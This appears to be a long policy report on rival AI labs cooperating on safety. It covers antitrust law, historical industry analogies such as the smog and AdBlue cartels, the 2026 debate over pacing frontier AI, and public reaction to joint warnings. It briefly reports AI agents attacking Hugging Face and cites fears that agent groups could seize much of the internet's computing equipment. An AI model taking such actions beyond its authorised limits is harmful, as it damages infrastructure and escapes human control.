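| Kidney biomarkers | US and European regulators, down to individual rats | Companies, with advice from regulators | Rule out a test, with little harm to existing drugs |
| Genetic risks of drugs | Outside researchers with access to the data | The consortium and its scientific partners | Confirm a danger, mostly in older drugs |
| Vaccine pledge | Regulators, who reviewed each company's trial | Companies, within regulators' rules | Sink one company's vaccine and help its rivals |
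| Tobacco research | Readers of published grant work, but not of the companies' internal studies | The industry's committee and lawyers | Threaten every sponsor's main product |
| Global Climate Coalition | Anyone, for the climate science; nobody outside, for its experts' advice | The coalition's members | Support limits that would hurt most members |

Five well-known cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, because several occur together. The tobacco case does show that publishing results isn't enough when the sponsors avoid the important questions. The kidney project shows the value of a regulator that can demand data and approve less than the companies want. If the companies had only published a joint paper saying that seven biomarkers outperformed the old tests, readers might never have learned that pathologists knew which treatment each rat had received.

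Competition between the sponsors didn't help much in the tobacco and climate cases. Cigarette companies competed hard for customers, but proof that smoking caused cancer would have hurt them all. The two-expert model of cheap talk predicts this, since a second adviser with the same bias has little reason to correct the first. Vaccine makers, in contrast, could benefit if a rival's trial failed.

Joint work by AI labs resembles each case in some ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models, which was closer to the original plan for the kidney project than what the drug companies did. But the labs chose the tests, and no regulator reviewed the underlying data. The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange gets even less outside scrutiny.

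Another major difference is that the tobacco and fossil-fuel companies tried to reassure people, while AI labs' joint texts mostly raise alarm. The tobacco companies wanted to calm smokers, and the Global Climate Coalition told US officials that there was "no need for rushing into any controls". An AI lab that followed the tobacco companies' example would hide evidence of danger and reassure the public, so the comparison fits a lab's claim that its current model is safe better than it fits a joint warning about future models.

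Companies can also exaggerate a danger when it suits them. The Global Climate Coalition played down climate change but commissioned frightening estimates of the cost of preventing it. In 1998, a trade newspaper used one of the coalition's studies to warn of economic damage of up to $120 billion, at least ten times the White House's estimate of $7 billion to $12 billion. According to Brulle, Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the studies, later said that they had intentionally not fully examined the costs of inaction. Companies' reassurances can also be true, as the vaccine makers showed within three months.

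## When does cooperation on safety become collusion?

In 2020, nine competing vaccine makers publicly pledged not to submit their vaccines for approval too early. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and those that could delay a product usually attract suspicion. No US agency appears to have challenged the pledge, probably because the companies promised little more than regulators already expected. AI labs that agreed to slow down could not point to a similar regulatory expectation.

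### What courts ban and what they weigh

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost every contract, so courts condemn only a few kinds outright, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. A company that makes such a deal can't defend itself by showing that the price was fair or that it meant well.

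Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". Whoever is suing must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, but they may still lose if they could have achieved it in a less restrictive way.

Courts don't accept every kind of benefit as a justification for cooperation between competitors. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A lab can argue that joint testing gives customers safer models, which is an ordinary benefit of cooperation. Its case is much weaker if it argues that competition to build AI is itself dangerous and should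 be reduced.

### Why a test differs from a delay

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each learned about flaws it could fix and remained free to decide what to release and when. A court would weigh such an exchange and probably approve it. The risk of collusion rises if labs tell each other about unreleased models, launch dates or prices, because a lab that knows its rival's plans knows how hard it has to compete. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of legal scrutiny may be why the 2025 exercise covered only public models.

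When rival labs agree to delay a model, they directly reduce what customers can buy. Suppose two labs split customers worth 30, and each can spend 10 to build a better model. Each makes 15 if neither builds it and 5 if both do. But a lab that builds alone wins customers worth 28 and makes 18, leaving 2 for its rival, so both build. If they agree not to, each makes 10 more than if both had built, and customers never get the better model. The labs gain this whether or not the model is dangerous, so a court would struggle to tell a sincere pause from one made for profit.

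Felstead considers a scheme in which a lab tells its competitors when a model fails a safety threshold, and all of them stop developing such models until they have dealt with the danger. He thinks that this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily treat it as a restriction of output, a classic antitrust violation.

A lab that pauses alone faces much less antitrust risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Felstead finds this distinction in OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it, and the two would then have an agreement.

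Labs can also ask the government for a pause. Since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against the trucking industry, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly petition the government, even when they want a law that would hurt their rivals. This protection covers a text like *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to act, but it wouldn't cover a private deal among the signatories to slow down while they wait for an answer.

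### US rules for joint research

Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research in 1984 with a law now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages instead of the usual three times that amount. The winning side can sometimes recover its legal fees.

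The act defines a joint venture broadly enough to include experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify. But the definition excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress could amend the act to cover pauses tied to a specific danger, provided the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

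Until recently, companies could also consult the guidelines on collaborating with competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a project. A research collaboration generally qualified if at least three independent groups outside it had the means and incentive to do similar research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might have met that test together, since Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI would have remained outside. A project involving all six members of the Frontier Model Forum would have had more difficulty meeting it.

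The two agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. They told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies do not appear to have issued a general replacement. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts about AI safety. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of them opposed a special exemption but many wanted guidance.

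Companies can still describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" saying whether the department expects to sue. This can be slow, but the department has moved quickly in an emergency. In July 2020 it told six drug companies, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories for COVID-19 antibody treatments. The companies had promised not to exchange prices. A lab could request a similar letter about a testing agreement. One of the Chamber's experts called for "prompt (!) responses" to such requests.

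### The smog case

By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of Los Angeles's smog to cars. American car makers began working on the problem together through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. This looked like the kind of cooperation safety researchers often ask for, because any company's discovery would be available to all.

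In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that since 1953 they had used their joint programme to avoid competing on pollution controls. Few drivers would pay extra for cleaner exhaust, since they gained little from it personally, but if one company developed a working device, California might require one on every car. According to the complaint, the companies agreed to install devices only on a date they all accepted, and to assess outsiders' patents jointly.

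The Justice Department described three delays. In 1961 the companies could have fitted all of their 1962 models with a device that recycled leaking engine gases, but they agreed to wait until 1963 outside California. Over the next two years they held back an improvement to the same device. In early 1964 they agreed to tell California that they couldn't install exhaust controls before the 1967 models.

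That June, California approved four exhaust devices made by other companies. Under state law, the approvals meant new cars would need exhaust controls from the 1966 model year. The car makers soon announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own technology.

The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and made them license the shared patents free to anyone who asked. For ten years, it also limited their exchange of confidential information about the technology and their joint statements to regulators about emission standards.

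If the complaint was right, the four competitors' 1964 message to California was a jointly authored finding about what engineers could do, and it was false. Their agreement was no evidence that it was true, because all four would have to pay for the devices. California learned the truth from companies that hoped to sell them. If AI labs jointly told a regulator that a safeguard was not yet feasible, it would make sense for the regulator to ask a company that sells safeguards.

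### Europe and the AdBlue tanks

EU law prohibits agreements whose aim or effect is to restrict competition. It allows an exception when an agreement brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gains, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. In principle, companies can use this defence for any agreement, though it rarely works for a cartel.

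A regulation from 2023 automatically exempts many joint research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of 25% or less. Several of the biggest AI labs together would probably exceed that share and have to assess their agreement case by case. The exemption also doesn't cover agreements that limit the partners' output or stop them from doing independent research in unrelated fields.

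In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over the equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. It sprays the exhaust with AdBlue, a urea solution that helps turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. More AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about exhaust-cleaning equipment. The Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on AdBlue tank sizes, how far a car should travel between refills and average AdBlue consumption. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required. Because they shared their plans, each could be confident that the others wouldn't use that technology fully, so none had to spend money on keeping up.

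Volkswagen's share of the fine was about €502 million and BMW's about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel. All of the companies accepted the findings to settle the case. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, without any price-fixing, so it reduced the fines. Volkswagen objected that the companies had never put what they discussed into practice and that customers had suffered no harm.

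The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardise the opening for filling the AdBlue tank, discuss the quality of the fluid and develop dosing software together. The same engineers had worked on both the lawful and the unlawful parts, so the technical subject of a meeting isn't enough to determine whether it is legal.

An AI version of this cartel would be easy to disguise as a safety standard. Suppose the law required labs to block 80% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and three labs knew how to block 95%. They could lawfully work together to measure the percentage. But if they agreed not to block more than 80%, they would be doing what the car makers did.

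EU guidelines from 2023 address this question for agreements on sustainability standards. One condition for the most lenient treatment is that every participant stays free to adopt a higher standard. The guidelines don't mention frontier AI safety, but the same condition would make a shared AI safety threshold much easier to defend.

### From a joint paper to an agreed pause

The table ranks the labs' main forms of cooperation roughly by legal risk in the United States. The actual risk depends on the details of each agreement.

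| Activity | Likely legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | Very low | Discussing launch plans or prices while drafting |
| Joint request to the government | Very low | A side deal on what signatories will do in the meantime |
| Tests of each other's released models | Low | Sharing details of future models |
| Shared risk threshold | Low to moderate | Forbidding stricter rules, or using the threshold to exclude rivals |
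| Agreed pause | High | No specific danger, no end date and no outside supervision |

A joint paper avoids collusion because it leaves each author's employer free to act as it likes. The 2025 chain-of-thought paper recommended that developers consider monitorability when deciding whether to release a model. If the employers had agreed to reject every model below a certain monitorability score, they would have come close to agreeing to a pause.

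The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety threshold also carries little risk of collusion, since each member decides for itself what counts as significant help and what to do about it. But companies can use safety standards against competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its model code. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to this campaign, even though many governments routinely turned the code into law. A lab standard that required a $50 million evaluation might similarly shut out a small developer.

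The Forum's private exchange of threat information carries a risk of collusion somewhere between that of joint tests and that of a shared threshold. Its rules let members use the information only for safety and security, which reduces the risk, but outsiders can't check whether members comply.

### The 2026 dispute over waivers

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging labs to slow development of the most advanced systems. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation between the labs, through a standards body or antitrust waivers. On 14 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company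 didn't expect to need a waiver for its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they seem to have been discussing different things. Lehane compared the labs' work to that of airlines, which share sensitive safety information, and existing law gives companies a lot of room to do that. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but his essay was about limiting the pace of development, and an agreement on pace is much harder to defend.

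Three days after Lehane spoke, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and three times their damages. Their case relies almost entirely on public remarks, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also believe a slowdown could hurt paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

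Competitors can make an illegal agreement in public, but the consumers still have to show that the companies made one. Executives who each say that AI is moving too fast have only expressed an opinion. Lehane confirmed joint work on safety but did not confirm that anyone had delayed a model. The consumers also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accept that argument, labs will have a reason to stop asking publicly what the law allows.

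### What the Banks and Schiff bill would permit

In July, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), S. 5105, which would create two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information and assistance about certain AI dangers in good faith. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if they first told the Justice Department which danger concerned them and what they planned to restrict.

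The dangers the bill covers include theft by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control or improves itself in ways that could lead to one of these harms. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, so a casual reader might miss that it also allows agreed pauses.

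S. 5105 has some strong safeguards. A company that claims the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what it did served another purpose. That could be hard to prove if a pause also saved the company billions in computing costs. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop the agreement if the company failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI risks overall.

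Other safeguards in the bill are weaker. It would require notice of a pause but not approval, and it sets no waiting period or time limit. The notice would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not know about the pause. This falls well short of the transparent, time-limited process Felstead suggested. The sponsors' summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), says that price-fixing, boycotts and market allocation would get no protection, but the text of S. 5105 applies that express limit only to sharing information. A court would probably still reject a pause designed to raise prices, because its purpose wouldn't be safety, but Congress could easily extend the limit to pauses.

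The summary lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the supporters. Just Security published an article supporting the bill on the grounds that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation and keeps companies from acting jointly against distillation. S. 5105 is modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

The bill's progress has been hard to follow. PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *S. 5105 (119th)*, lists it as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill's sponsors have also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Bob Latta, a Republican congressman, offered a similar amendment to the House version (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). In mid-September a person familiar with the matter said the legislation had become part of the defence bill,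 according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before negotiations.

The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the defence bill on 6 October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Chamber also warned that the 2015 cyber law would expire in December 2026 unless Congress renewed it. It isn't clear whether the final bill will include the AI exemption.

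### Is a new exemption necessary?

Several lawyers think the labs can do most of what they need under existing law. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that the labs have more room to cooperate than the debate over waivers suggests, and that they can do so in several ways, with different degrees of protection and oversight (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). One member of the Chamber's panel suggested that the labs could work through a standard-setting organisation. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A third feared that if agencies began weighing lost competition against safety, companies would ask them to consider many other social goals.

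These arguments are convincing for joint papers, tests and warnings about flaws, but less so for a pause, which a court might condemn before hearing any evidence about safety. A lab might also fear an investigation even if it expected to win. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW after they agreed with California on stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the case five months later without action. A company can't be sure that officials will always use antitrust law for its intended purpose, and one of the Chamber's experts, who opposed an exemption, admitted having little confidence in today's agencies.

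Ferguson said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of the labs' requests. In his view, companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want barriers against new competitors. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, declined to prejudge the question. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse", though they also proposed a way to structure safety talks.

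Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller competitor, called the labs' plan "a wolf in sheep's clothing, a cartel by another name". In an essay, he accused them of using fear to bend competition rules and dictate terms to everyone else. Lehane replies that companies in many industries have helped each other with safety. The bill's supporters can add that it would leave companies liable for anything they did in bad faith.

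Gomez also has a stake in what the labs do. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed only their own work, Cohere would have more time to catch up. But it would lose out if the three wrote rules that every developer had to meet, especially if compliance cost a small company almost as much as a large one. His criticism therefore applies better to the labs' planned standards body than to a pause. The labs could answer much of it by letting smaller developers vote on the standards and publishing what it costs to comply.

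## Who believes a joint warning, and whom does it serve?

Gomez's complaint that the big labs exploit fear is a claim about their motives, and readers make similar guesses when they decide how much to trust a joint warning. Researchers do not appear to have tested how people react to joint warnings from AI labs, but they have run experiments on company-funded research, statements that go against the speaker's interest, and messages about scientific agreement.

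### Experiments on audiences

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed American doctors summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed its funder as a drug company, listed it as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or left it out. Among the 269 doctors who responded, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a very rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. But the odds after a company-funded trial were 0.52 times those after an NIH-funded one, and this gap was much the same for more and less rigorous trials.

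If the two effects multiply, a very rigorous company trial still had about 1.6 times the odds of a moderately rigorous NIH trial. Good research could outweigh the doctors' suspicion, but it didn't reduce it.

Those trials made the sponsor's product look good, whereas a warning about AI may make a lab's product look bad. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave students an argument about the power of the courts, supposedly from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts but was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when arguing for stronger ones. A lab's warning should likewise persuade people who think it hurts the lab, but not those who think it is an advertisement.

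Agreement among several people is also more persuasive when they seem independent. Harkins and Petty (1987), in *Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect*, found that students were more persuaded when three people each gave one argument than when one person gave all three. The advantage largely disappeared if the students believed the three had worked as a committee. But people are bad at noticing dependence that nobody points out. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave people several articles making the same claim. They believed it about as strongly when every article relied on one original source as when each had its own. Readers of the intelligence-explosion paper could easily make the same mistake, since its 22 authors used a single set of estimates.

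The largest relevant experiment is about climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told one group of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A second group also learned that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group saw neither message.

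The average person who saw the first message gave a higher estimate of scientific agreement than about 68% of the control group. The message had much less effect on people's own beliefs about climate change, where the equivalent figure was 52% to 54%, and it didn't directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists see a crisis had no further effect. Both messages worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists, probably because they had underestimated the agreement most.

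Like warnings from climate scientists, a joint AI warning may do more to correct the public's idea of what researchers think than to change what people want from government. But unlike climate scientists, the labs sell the thing they warn about, so their warning may not even correct that idea.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

The signatories of the July 2026 statement wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. AI's abilities might then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They argued that society may need time to respond, but that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world control how fast automated AI development advances.

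Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, 533 (47%) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to the first-day copy. Only 18 worked elsewhere, so Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, were almost absent. The total passed 1,200 the next day and later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The senior names were spread more evenly across the labs. They included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders. Meta's presence was new. The heads of three labs signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, but Time magazine noted that nobody from Meta did.

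About 70 signatories added personal comments, which differ much more than the shared text suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing "could do more harm than good" without proper care, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature a "conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

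The headlines left out much of this. A CNN story was titled *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC11, 2026), although the signatories had asked only for the means to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". His claim was also too broad, since Gao and some others plainly did want to slow down.

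Sam Altman told reporters the day after the employees' statement was released that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's later endorsement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the company had helped write the text. Its staff also had less to fear from signing than they would have had from joining an open revolt.

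### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

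Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its own staff's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety work before models reached critical levels of ability, but he didn't propose to stop training models.

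The essay came a few days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Coxon had signed the July statement by name.

Amodei's rivals responded within hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that a slower pace was needed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Public agreement among four such competitors is remarkable, but these short posts committed nobody to a limit, a date or even Amodei's first step.

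### The response in politics and public opinion

Some state politicians had already asked for more than the labs offered. In a 4 September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing. In July, the labs' employees had instead asked a government to act.

President Trump rejected the warnings at first. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, and later called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, dismissed the calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

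On 29 September, however, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Sacks praised them for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

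Trump's position remained mixed in November. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026) that he didn't "mind guardrails" if they left the United States ahead of China. About two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). The White House had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline is a small part of the international effort that the July signatories wanted. In Congress, the main proposal to help labs slow down together was still the Banks and Schiff antitrust exemption.

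In November, Amodei tried to give Congress a more definite proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined legislation with five elements, including mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

The public was more receptive than the president. Most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll described in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). A CBS News poll from the same week, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, suggested that people wanted development slowed but not stopped.

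In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, which was Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of his handling of AI.

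The polls don't show that the labs' warnings caused all of this. The pollsters asked their questions after a summer of hacking incidents and product launches, and they didn't compare people who had heard the warnings with those who hadn't. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control, so some of the demand for a slower pace may come from fear for jobs. To find out whether agreement between rivals matters, researchers could show people the same warning signed by one lab, by several competitors or by independent academics.

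### What the labs might gain

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. If advertising were the main purpose, labs would probably boast about power in general and keep quiet about embarrassing details. Amodei's essay partly fits this pattern, since he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he also discusses safety incidents at his company, Anthropic. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that people had used Claude in attempts to make bioweapons and spy on Ukraine, which few business customers would find attractive.

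The blogger Scott Alexander adds in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the people now issuing these warnings said the same things before they had companies to promote. This is true of Amodei, who helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. His earlier work is good evidence that he believes what he says, though an honest warning can still help sales.

A second suspicion concerns share offerings. According to ABC News, the labs used the attention around Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. The timing fits, since Amodei published his essay on 12 September and Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas...* (2026). But the warnings also followed the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's departure, which might well have led sincere people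 to speak up at the same time.

Some signatories had no share offering ahead of them, which is better evidence on whether the warning was meant to sell shares. Google and Meta have been public companies for many years, and their employees made up 22% of the July signatories. OpenAI also postponed its offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words, which a company using safety to sell shares would be unlikely to do. The delay may not have hurt OpenAI much, however, since Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

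In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described a path to a value above $2 trillion. The warning is weak evidence for or against the company's sincerity. A company that hides a serious risk from investors may face lawsuits, so its lawyers would want such a warning whether or not its executives were frightened.

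According to Alexander, the most popular suspicion is that the labs want rules that would shut out smaller competitors. If so, we would expect newer labs not to sign and the proposals to impose large fixed costs on everyone. The July statement doesn't fit this well, because it proposed no rules for developers and its signatories included John Schulman and several colleagues at Thinking Machines, a newer lab that such rules could hurt.

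Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require every lab to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would reassure a company in the lead more than one trying to catch up. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would mostly hurt companies that copy the leaders, although it denies ever seeking a ban on open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run). But a speed limit on the most advanced AI would restrict Anthropic before it restricted a company several months behind.

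Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, sees another benefit. She told ABC News that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the military use of AI. But Amodei's main example was a real hacking incident, which would be an odd choice for a distraction from existing dangers. Any distraction also had limited effect, since data centres were still prominent in midterm campaigns that October and the public still worried about jobs. A company could prefer one subject to another without managing to change the conversation, though, so this is weak evidence about the labs' intentions.

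### Reasons to think the warnings are sincere

If the danger were mainly a corporate invention, researchers outside the companies should be much less worried than those inside. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a later survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

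These researchers may share some of the labs' assumptions, and they have careers in the same field. But they would gain little from a rise in Anthropic's share price or from rules against its competitors. Their concern is a strong reason to reject the idea that the labs made the danger up, but a much weaker reason to accept the labs' remedies. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine and still objects to letting the industry design its own regulation.

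Personal sacrifice is also evidence of sincerity. Most employees probably gave up little by signing the July statement by name, whereas Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the industry. His resignation is stronger evidence of his own beliefs than hundreds of signatures are of what the signatories believe, but it doesn't show how many colleagues agreed with him.

### What the labs did

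In July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index*, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some of the companies had made pausing conditional on what competitors did. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, but no company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential disaster.

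The institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. A panel less worried about AI risk would probably have given higher grades. But readers can check the weakened pledges by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect anything the labs did after *Pacing the Frontier*. The table adds later events described by Axios, Basu and Amodei.

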